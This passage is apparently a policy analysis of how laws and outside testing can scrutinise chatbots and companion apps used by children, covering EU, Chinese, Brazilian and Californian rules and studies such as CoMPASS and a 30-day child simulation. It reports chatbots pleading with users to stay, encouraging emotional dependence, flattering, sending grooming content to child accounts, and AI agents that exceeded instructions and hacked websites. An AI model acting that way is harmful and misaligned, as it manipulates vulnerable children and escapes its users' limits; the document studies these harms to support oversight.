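These rules protect only the children whom a company recognises as children, and age-estimation software misses some. The rules also cover only paid advertising. Kopp cites a skincare brand that a 15-year-old influencer helped create, which sold out within an hour of its launch at the retailer Sephora. TikTok limits how advertisers can target teenagers, but those limits don't apply to the ordinary videos it recommends, including an influencer's posts about her own brand. A ban on advertisements would likewise not cover a chatbot that suggests a brand without being paid to.

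A company that makes its money from subscriptions instead of advertisements still has an incentive to keep children talking, because a 16-year-old who forms a habit may pay for it later.

### What dependence costs a company

Companies can also lose money when children become dependent on their products. Families sue, legislators pass bans, and parents stop trusting the brand. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors after such lawsuits, and New York's new law also exposes companies to penalties.

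Companies that try to keep users from leaving also risk annoying them. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a goodbye exchange from a fictional companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply and 70 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The average after the "one more thing" hook was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that crude pleading would drive users away, while the tactic that held people longest would not. New York's law has a similar gap, because the hook is less obviously an emotional appeal than "I need you".

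Lawsuits discourage a company only if they are likely enough. Suppose a feature that hooks users adds $1 million a year to an app's income but also creates a yearly risk of a $50 million judgment. If that risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, and the feature is still profitable. At 5 percent, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million, which is more than the feature brings in. An executive who expects to leave within two years may ignore the risk.

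The best evidence of which incentive is stronger would be companies' records of what managers did when a new version kept children talking longer but also made more of them dependent. If managers usually rejected such versions, the fear of losses is probably restraining them. If they usually launched them, or paid bonuses for time spent in the app, the reward for engagement is stronger. Researchers could also repeat the goodbye study with dozens of apps that earn money in different ways, since one polite app can't show whether profit explains the difference.

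New York's law will allow another test once it takes effect. Researchers could pose as 14-year-olds in New York and in a state without such a law, say goodbye to the same apps, and see whether the apps plead with them to stay. If a company removed the pleading only in New York, it probably thought the pleading was worth keeping elsewhere. If it removed the pleading everywhere, it may have feared more lawsuits or just found one version cheaper to run than two.

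## Whether the number of users is the right trigger

No regulator can examine every chatbot, companion app and talking toy, so supporters of outside scrutiny have to decide where it should start. One answer, based on scale, is to start with the systems that reach the most children. The European Union, China and Brazil have all put user thresholds into laws that cover, or could cover, AI systems, but only Brazil's threshold counts children. Other laws apply to any system that can do certain things, such as keep up a relationship with its user, regardless of how many users it has.

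### Europe's threshold of 45 million

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, with many more duties for the largest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can put a platform or search engine in the top group once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population.

The reasoning behind the threshold resembles the case for scrutinising AI systems because of their scale. The European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that very large services create risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, and that their failures may be "particularly complex to identify and address". It calls the threshold "well calibrated", mainly because the rule had covered more services than expected, of many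 kinds, and had quickly brought in fast-growing marketplaces such as Temu. This shows that the rule works as written, but not that a threshold of 45 million users is better than one of 20 million.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as very large platforms. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including negative effects on minors and on users' mental well-being. It will also have to undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

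OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The feature passed the threshold quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives OpenAI's earlier declarations as 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in March 2025, just under the threshold. Six months later the figure was 120.4 million.

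The Commission took about ten months after that declaration to designate ChatGPT, and OpenAI then had four more months to comply. The online shop Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated two months later. The Commission probably took longer with ChatGPT because it had to decide whether a chatbot was the kind of service the law covers, since the size of ChatGPT's audience can't explain the difference.

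### Whether the rule covers ordinary conversation

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. But much of what people type into it needs no search, and it's unclear whether the extra duties cover those conversations. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives an example based on reporting by Politico. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for.

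For children, the gap could include the conversations in which attachment is most likely to form. A child who asks for today's football scores will probably set off a search, but one who writes that nobody sat with her at lunch probably won't.

The legal case for covering her conversation rests on the phrase "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI must assess risks from these as well as from its service, and they think the chat function could count as one. In its announcement, the Commission likewise claims the power to investigate "any related system". It would also be odd to make a company study its effect on children's mental well-being but leave out the conversations in which children talk about how they feel.

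Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT functions as a search engine even when it answers from memory, because its training compressed much of the web into the model. They also think that all of its users should count towards the 45 million threshold, since ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. Their argument fits a child who asks who started a war, but it fits poorly for the girl at lunch, who isn't looking for information.

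A precedent on the other side is Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messaging, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. ChatGPT's conversations are also private, but the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model rather than from another user. The text of the ChatGPT decision might settle some of this, but it was still unpublished on 3 September, according to Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). Mast considers the classification reasonable but warns that some of the rules fit chatbots imperfectly, because legislators wrote them for services that distribute other people's content.

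A chatbot can also come under the rules because it is part of a designated social network. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* reports that the Commission said a language model could be in scope if a company builds it into a designated service. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X that covers the chatbot Grok. Snapchat's My AI and Meta's assistant in Instagram could raise similar questions.

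Separate companion apps are harder to classify. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) describes products such as Character.AI as being in a regulatory grey zone. Character.AI might count as a platform, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Lorente and Gardhouse make that argument about the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can share. But an app that offers one private companion, doesn't search the web and publishes nothing may be neither a platform nor a search engine, so it could escape the extra duties even with 100 million European users.

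### China's lower thresholds

China decides which AI companion services to regulate by what they do. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to systems that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess the service's safety before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. The provider must do both again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when new technology changes it significantly.

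The monthly user threshold is 1/450 of Europe's, so a companion app would reach it long before becoming well known. App stores also have to check that an app has completed its assessment before they list it, which makes it harder for a small company to go unnoticed.

The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors applies regardless of how many users a service has. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Companies also may not encourage emotional dependence, or keep people from leaving by continuing the conversation, as several American companion apps did when researchers said goodbye.

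The measures have weaknesses as a model for external scrutiny. The company assesses itself, and officials normally review only its written report. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation damages someone's health, although officials can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service. The same rules forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so a regulator that can protect children from manipulative companions can also control the companions' political content.

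The measures also exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational products that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. This spares maths tutoring software an unnecessary assessment. But children often confide in general-purpose chatbots, and a company could describe its chatbot as a question-answering service while children treat it as a friend.

### Brazil's count of children

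Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, enacted in September 2025 and in force since March 2026, comes closest to applying the argument from scale. It covers digital products aimed at children or that children are likely to use, which would include many chatbots. An internet service with more than one million registered users under 18 in Brazil must publish a report every six months on complaints, moderation, how it identifies children's accounts, and how it manages risks to children's health and safety.

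One million is roughly 2 percent of Brazil's children, so the threshold is low enough to cover a service well before most of them use it. But the company writes the report itself, so the duty is much weaker than an independent audit. A 12-year-old who registers as 25 also may not be counted.

Several of the statute's other duties have no fixed threshold. How strictly they apply depends on the number of users, the size of the company and how much control it has over content. A small firm therefore still has to consider them, but it can't work out exactly what they require just by counting its users.

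### Laws triggered by what a system can do

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, like New York's new law, has no minimum number of users. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI.

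The EU's AI Act also forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The rule applies to a companion app with 500 child users as much as to ChatGPT. But nobody routinely checks the small app, so a regulator may learn of a violation only after a child gets hurt.

| Law | Trigger | Threshold | What follows | Are children counted separately? |
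|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Size, for platforms and search engines | 45 million average monthly users | Risk assessment, yearly audit, data for researchers | No |
| China, safety assessment | Ongoing emotional interaction, then size | Launch, then 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Company assessment that officials review | No, but the assessment must cover users' ages |
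| China, ban for minors | Virtual partner or relative | None | Prohibition | No count needed |
| Brazil, 2025 statute | Number of children | More than 1 million registered users under 18 | Public report every six months | Yes |
| California, 2025 law | Ability to sustain a relationship | None | Crisis procedure and reminders | No |
| New York, S9051B | Adaptive conversation | None | Ban on particular features | No count needed |

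A chatbot's capability is harder to measure than its number of users. Almost any modern chatbot can meet some social needs, so California's wording could cover nearly all of them, though a narrow reading would cover only products sold as companions. None of these laws is triggered by a measured level of persuasion, although researchers can now measure it in adults.

Some AI laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of its abilities. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute may be a sensible sign of some dangers, but it is a poor guide to persuasiveness. The maker of a companion app could use Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing among drafts to make a model far below the threshold much more persuasive.

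### What a large threshold gets right

The best argument for a high threshold is that regulators have limited time. The Commission now has 28 services in its top group, while there are hundreds of companion products. An office that can study 28 services properly might have time for only a brief look at each of ten times as many.

A large service can also do more total damage than a small one even if it is safer. In the simulated emergencies that JCOTS described, general-purpose chatbots replied appropriately over 80 percent of the time and companion apps 22 percent. Suppose 10,000 teenagers in crisis write to a large general-purpose chatbot and 100 write to a small companion app. At those rates, the chatbot could reply badly to nearly 2,000 of them and the companion app to 78. A regulator who could inspect only one would prevent more bad replies by improving the chatbot. But a parent choosing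 between them has more reason to worry about the companion app, because it is more likely to reply badly to any one child.

A high threshold also spares small firms the fixed cost of an audit, but it does not guarantee quick enforcement. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If a case against OpenAI took as long, a child who was 13 when the Commission designated ChatGPT would be 15 by the time the company was fined.

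### Two services and their children

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot that can search the web has 50 million monthly users in the EU, and 1 percent of them are children. A companion app has 900,000 users, and 80 percent of them are children. The companion app has more child users than the chatbot, 720,000 compared with 500,000, but its total is far below the EU's threshold, which the chatbot passes.

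China's thresholds would work better here, because the companion app would need an assessment at launch and another when it reached 100,000 monthly users. Brazil's would cover neither service, since both have fewer than a million child users, so counting children solves the problem only if the threshold is low enough.

Even an accurate count of users would not show how much time children spend with a system. If each child spends ten minutes a week with the chatbot and five hours a week with the companion, the weekly totals are about 83,000 hours for the chatbot and 3.6 million for the companion. Any effect that builds up with use would be far more likely in the companion's users.

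A threshold applied to each service separately can also miss the effects of a shared model. A company could run ten companion apps on one model, each with five million European users. Each app would be well below the 45 million threshold, but one mistake in the model could affect all 50 million people.

### Relying on the company's own count

Companies supply the user figures that lead to designation. PPC Land points out that the Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the method behind them, though it can ask a company to explain its calculation. The method hardly mattered for ChatGPT, whose declared figure was three and a half times the threshold. Roblox declared 46.6 million, so a count 4 percent lower would have kept it out of the top group. Nothing suggests that Roblox or OpenAI miscounted, but a company close to the threshold has a reason to prefer a method that gives a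 lower figure.

The incentive would be stronger if the law counted children, because they are much harder to count. Suppose the two services in the example use software that recognises 90 percent of children but mistakes 5 percent of adults for children. It would flag about 2.9 million people as children on the chatbot, most of them adults, and 657,000 on the companion app. The chatbot would seem to have more than four times as many children as the companion app, when it actually has fewer.

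A statistician who knew both error rates could correct for them and recover the true figure of 500,000. But if the software flagged 6 percent of adults as children and the company believed it flagged 5 percent, the corrected estimate for the chatbot would be almost 1.1 million. The same mistake would barely change the estimate for the companion app, because it has so few adult users. An outsider would therefore need to test the age-estimation software before anyone could rely on a count of children for a service used mostly by adults.

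### Using more than one trigger

Legislators can use different triggers for different rules. China requires a first assessment based on the kind of service and another based on the number of users, while its ban on virtual partners for minors has no threshold. The cost of compliance supports a similar division elsewhere. Rules that are cheap to follow, such as a ban on AI systems claiming to miss a child, would apply to every company, and more expensive yearly audits only to large ones.

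A middle option is a short safety test before launch for any app that offers companionship to children. The test would have to be cheap enough for a small company. It would also miss problems that appear only after months of use, which is a reason to repeat it as an app grows.

The Commission must evaluate the whole DSA by 17 November 2027, and it accepted in its 2025 report that generative AI may force it to reconsider whether the law's categories still fit. Companies already publish their European user numbers every six months. If the EU also required them to estimate how many users are under 18 and to publish the error rates of their method, regulators could see whether the services with more than 45 million users are the ones most children use.

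## Whether outsiders can detect the influence

External scrutiny is worthwhile only if it finds problems that a company has missed or kept quiet. Most audits and tests are much better at catching a chatbot that sends a 13-year-old sexual messages than one that gradually makes a million children slightly lonelier, or slightly surer of one side's case on immigration. Anyone can read the sexual messages and see the problem, but a chatbot may cause the gradual changes without ever sending a reply that looks wrong.

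### What Adam's Law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of its three authors. The law keeps the definition of a companion chatbot from California's 2025 law, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, according to a law firm's commentary, *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

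The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to do their own assessment of the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or substantially change an existing one. The assessment must summarise the test results, describe the methods and list any outside experts consulted. Operators that used only public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) must explain why. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. They don't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, but they must publish a general description of their protections.

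According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required a yearly assessment covering how risks differ by age and which weaknesses make children vulnerable. The final text doesn't require either, so an operator could assess 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds together.

By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The chatbot may still remember information needed to keep the child safe, such as a peanut allergy, which New York's law may not allow. Outsiders can easily check most of these settings by opening a child's account and seeing whether the chatbot remembers the previous day's conversation or stops after an hour.

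Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". Compliance with this requirement is harder to check, because a chatbot may do these things only in some conversations.

### What the auditors examine, and who reads their reports

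Operators must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, every two years after that, and before any substantial change that would, by their own assessment, increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion apps. Those apps did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the simulated emergencies that JCOTS described, so the first audits will probably miss many of the riskier products.

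Auditors mainly check whether a company has the required policies and follows them. They can see the documents they reasonably need, but the law doesn't specify whether these include children's conversations. It also doesn't require auditors to test the chatbot themselves.

An audit of this kind might have noticed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. But an audit every two years can easily miss an update that a company launches and withdraws within days. An extra audit depends on the company's own assessment showing a higher risk, and a company that doesn't test for flattery won't detect a higher risk from it.

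The operator keeps the full audit report. The attorney general receives a summary within 30 business days, and the public gets a "high-level summary" on the operator's website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", but the operator may black out trade secrets and private details, and the state must keep the report confidential.

The final law gives researchers no access to the audits. The bill's April 2026 version would have given them anonymised, aggregated audit data, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The attorney general would also have published a yearly report on common failings across the industry, which the committee expected to cost a large amount each year. At one stage, the bill would have required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, according to the bill history published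 by the news organisation CalMatters (2026). Under the final law, nobody outside the companies is likely to see enough full reports to compare them.

The statute contains two versions of its audit rules, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on registering AI auditors. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The version that should therefore apply omits the other's requirements that audit reports describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Legislators presumably expected AB 1405 to cover these points.

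### Harms that Adam's Law leaves out

The law lists four kinds of harm that operators must consider:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Gradual change in belief isn't on the list. If a chatbot swayed children with accurate but one-sided facts about immigration, no child would be injured, cheated or severely distressed, and an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied.

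The list also handles small emotional effects poorly. A slight rise in loneliness across millions of children could push tens of thousands past a worrying level, but few of them would have changed enough for anyone to call the harm severe. The words "reasonable child" may exclude harm that only an unusually anxious or isolated child would suffer. The rule against encouraging emotional reliance fills part of this gap, because it doesn't require proof that a child was harmed.

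In *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (April 2026), a business coalition called defining harm "one of the most important, and difficult, tasks ahead". There is good reason to be careful about counting a change of opinion as harm. If the state does so, officials may have to decide which opinions children should hold, as Chinese officials already can under rules on "socialist core values". An auditor could avoid judging which opinions are right by measuring whether a chatbot argues harder for one side than for the other.

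### Audits and data under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader list of risks, including negative effects on public debate and elections, so an auditor can at least ask about political persuasion. Companies must publish their yearly audits and their own risk assessments, though they can remove confidential passages. ChatGPT's first audit report will probably appear in early 2028.

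The DSA also lets researchers request data that a company hasn't published. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company is based, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the research and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken security. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

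These powers don't apply to services below the EU's user threshold, and it's still unclear whether they cover the ordinary conversations in which a child confides in ChatGPT. Companies may also resist giving researchers access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public. Disputes over access to private chats are likely to be harder.

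### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm before and after launch, how they make money from engagement and how they approve characters. Records of these practices would show whether a company kept a feature it knew was making children dependent.

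The FTC appears to have published no findings from its chatbot inquiry yet. Its similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. If the chatbot inquiry takes as long, a child who was 13 when it began will be nearly 17 when the FTC reports.

There's no sign that a separate, newer FTC investigation covers children's attachment to chatbots. It followed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked websites. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed the two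 companies.

### Testers who pose as children

Outsiders can test these systems without waiting for regulators. For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had adult testers talk to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, they logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation or encouragement of addictive use.

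If a filter is supposed to block sexual role-play with minors, even a few clear transcripts of such role-play show that it has failed. They are also strong evidence that the product could respond very badly to a child's account.

But the count can't show how often real children had such conversations. The testers chose the characters and decided what to say next, and a 13-year-old who wanted help with a story might not have seen anything similar. One bad conversation can also produce dozens of "interactions", and another team might have counted them differently. The count doesn't measure how any child would have been affected, and it predates Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors.

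Outside tests are easier to compare when they follow a fixed procedure. De Freitas and colleagues used one when they said goodbye to companion apps, so they could report a percentage for every app. ParentsTogether's less structured method was better for finding unexpected problems.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of every 10,000. The chance that a single test misses the problem is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, that number has to fall to 0.05:

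0.9999^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

At five minutes per conversation, 30,000 tests would take people 2,500 hours, or 50 times as long as ParentsTogether's testers spent. AI systems that play the user could run them much faster. People would still have to check the conversations the software flagged, but they could easily manage that. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, there would be about 30 false alarms alongside about three real failures.

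Seeing a failure once doesn't establish how common it is. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent would take roughly a million test conversations, and the estimate would be accurate only if those conversations resembled the ones children actually have. The operator of a chatbot with ten million conversations a day could instead count failures in real conversations.

### Scoring a whole conversation

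Many tests assess one reply at a time, but a child may grow fond of a chatbot over many conversations. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026) tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more attached.

An AI model played the user. It began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework, and then followed instructions to push the relationship further. In some conversations it treated the chatbot more and more like a person. In others it declared its affection, or handed over its decisions and let the chatbot replace its friends. A fourth type of conversation combined all three behaviours, and a control group had none. Each of the five types was run five times for every pairing of four invented users with eight models, making 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges.

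Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, then scored every reply on seven signs, such as whether the chatbot returned the user's affection or accepted a role as a substitute for friends. A 0 meant the chatbot kept a boundary, and a 3 meant it actively encouraged the bond. Both judges gave one Grok model a 3 for telling a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

The Claude judge gave six of the eight models significantly higher overall scores when all three kinds of pressure were combined. The exceptions were the two Claude models. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Models from the same company tended to score similarly regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter and that companies could reduce the problem.

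The judges agreed much more on which models were worse than on how bad they were. Claude gave a 0 to 52 percent of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 9 percent. The worst model's average score was 7.1 times the best model's when Claude judged, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did. Singh and colleagues also compared each single kind of pressure with the control conversations for every model, and the judges reached different verdicts in 10 of the 24 comparisons. A regulator could reasonably use such scores to decide which chatbots to examine first, but not yet to decide which ones pass.

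The same Claude model played the user and served as the main judge, which raises a concern about bias because Claude models came out best. GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, so biased judging probably doesn't explain the result. The way Claude played the user could still have affected the ranking.

CoMPASS also has a large gap as a test of children's safety, because its users were aged 22 to 58. The researchers left out minors because the right reply to a child may differ from the right reply to an adult. Its conversations were also short, at 12 exchanges, compared with a friendship that lasts for months. In a single trial of 36 exchanges, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved".

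### A month with a simulated child

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (June 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tried to study children, and for longer, by simulating users aged 3 to 29 who talked with a chatbot every day for 30 days.

Each simulated user starts with a personality and scores between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety. Every morning, software chooses an event for the day and turns the scores into the user's private thoughts. An AI model then plays the user for up to seven exchanges with the chatbot. In the evening, another AI model changes each score by at most 0.2 based on what happened, and the program saves a summary for later days.

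GPT-4.1 scores the chatbot's replies each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (safest). When a day scores 0 or 1, it checks for an earlier reply that may have led to the problem and also takes a point off the score for the day of that reply. For example, a reply that went along with a child's anger at a classmate might look harmless on Day 2 but lead to dangerous advice on Day 5.

The researchers tested six models on 24 risks, with users at three levels of vulnerability, for a total of 432 simulated months. The models did worst at keeping users from trusting them too much (2.64 out of 4) and from depending on them emotionally (2.78).

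When teenagers drew a chatbot into an intimate relationship, all six models handled moderately vulnerable teenagers worse than highly or barely vulnerable ones. The models' safeguards may respond to open distress but miss a teenager who gradually asks for secrecy or exclusivity. Testers who only play children in crisis could therefore overestimate how safe a chatbot is.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a simulation needs about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, to give a stable result. Their evidence for these conclusions is weaker. They calculated the share of trials in which the average score to date was at least as high as the Day 1 score. By Day 30, that share ranged across the six models from only 38 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 56 percent for GPT-4o.

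That measure would fall even if the chatbots never got worse. If many people each rolled a die 30 times and compared their average so far with their first roll, the share whose average was at least as high as their first roll would start at 100 percent, because the two are equal after one roll. After 30 rolls, nearly everyone's average would be close to 3.5, which is lower than the first roll for anyone who began with a 4, 5 or 6, so the share would fall to about half. It can fall below half when scores bunch near the top of the scale. Comparing average scores on Day 1 and Day 30 would better test whether chatbots become less safe.

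### Whether simulated children resemble real ones

Three experts rescored 100 of the simulated episodes, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4.1's (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports GPT-4.1's scoring of the chatbots' replies, but doesn't show that the simulated children behave like real ones. Experts also helped choose which AI models would play each age group, but the main text includes no comparison with real children's chats.

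A simulation is best at showing what a chatbot will say. If the chatbot tells a simulated 14-year-old that it loves her, it would probably say the same to a real one who typed the same words, but a real 14-year-old might not type them. GPT-4o played the 3- to 6-year-olds, and it learned mostly from text written by people older than that. Real children mishear questions, change the subject, get called to dinner and lose interest for a month.

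A simulation can't show what a chatbot does to a child. When a simulated girl's separation anxiety rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the increase comes from an AI model's assumptions about children. A regulator who treated it as evidence of harm would be assuming what they needed to prove.

Researchers could check whether simulated children behave like real ones by asking families to donate their children's conversations with chatbots. They could then see whether the simulated children raise the same subjects and escalate at the same speed, and whether the chatbots that look safest in simulations also look safest in the donated chats. Until then, simulations are a cheap way to find replies that people should look at, without exposing any real child to harm.

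### What parents can see

Parents may be better placed than any tester to notice the influence, because they know the child. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from six parenting forums. All the posts were about young people's use of AI companions, including ordinary chatbots used for company. The researchers checked an AI model's sorting against their own, then used the model to sort the posts by topic.

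| Topic | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice, as a use | 31% | 19% |
| Romance or sex, as a use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what a parent can notice. A child who talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. is tired the next day, which would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a chat. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend doesn't leave the child tired, and it looks much like any other conversation.

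Parents' responses fit this explanation. They described restricting use in 39 percent of their posts, monitoring it in 37 percent, and using the chatbot with their child in only 3 percent. One parent knew that her daughter was deleting chats.

The comparison is rough because the parents and teenagers came from different families, many of the parents had younger children, and parents often post because something has already gone wrong. Only seven people, or 5 percent, mentioned emotional support as a benefit in their posts.

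Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about using complaints as evidence. Adam's Law requires operators to accept reports from the public, and the attorney general must set up a complaints system by 2028. If parents mostly notice sexual content and late nights, most complaints will be about those. Few complaints about emotional reliance or changed beliefs would not mean that either is rare.

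### Detecting a small change in children

To find out whether a chatbot changes children, researchers have to measure the children, ideally in a randomised trial. The number of children needed in each group depends on *d*, the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the study needs about 1,570 children per group, or 3,140 in all.

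A real trial would need more children because some would drop out. In the survey of Character.AI users, only 37 percent answered again a year later. At that rate, each group would need to start with about 4,200 children. Some children would also ignore the chatbot they were given. If half the children did, the average difference would shrink to 0.05 standard deviations, and the number needed would quadruple to nearly 6,300 per group, before allowing for dropout.

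A university would find it expensive to recruit enough children for such a study, but a company with ten million child users could recruit them in a day. The company could also compare two versions of its own chatbot, one that remembers a child's troubles and one that doesn't. An auditor with 30,000 test conversations could not detect such an effect on children, because the replies might all look harmless.

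### Matching the method to the harm

| Question | What can answer it | Why the other methods fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Will the chatbot send sexual messages, encourage self-harm or plead with a child to stay? | Tests by outsiders | Parents see only their own child's chats |
| Does it flatter children or favour one side in politics? | Many paired tests that change only who is asking or which side they take | A single reply can look reasonable |
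| How many children get dangerous replies, and are the lonely ones affected most? | Company data | Testers choose what to say, so their rates don't apply to real children |
| Did managers keep a feature after learning that it made children dependent? | Company records | The chatbot's replies don't reveal why it gives them |
| Does it change children's beliefs, loneliness or friendships? | Randomised trials | Neither chat logs nor simulations show what the child would have been like without it |

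Tests by outsiders need the least permission, so regulators and researchers can start now. Company data matter most for judging how large a problem is. For example, Adam's Law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a prosecutor can't count the affected children from a few test accounts.

None of the laws discussed here requires a trial that could detect slow changes in children's beliefs. An auditor can find out whether a chatbot is one-sided, and company data can show how many children asked it about politics. Those facts would help researchers decide whether a trial is worth running, but they wouldn't show that any child's beliefs had changed.

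### The privacy of children's chats

The main objection to using company data is that children never agreed to let auditors read their chats. Removing a child's name may not hide her identity, because the chat may mention her school, her street and her best friend. A collection of such chats would also attract hackers and police. Adam's Law adds to this risk by requiring companies to keep records of some conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years, although those records could help a family find out what happened.

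The objection is a strong argument against handing over transcripts in bulk, but most of the questions in the table can be answered without doing so. Tests use invented children, and researchers running trials can ask children and parents for consent. An auditor measuring rates needs only counts, which the company can produce on its own computers.

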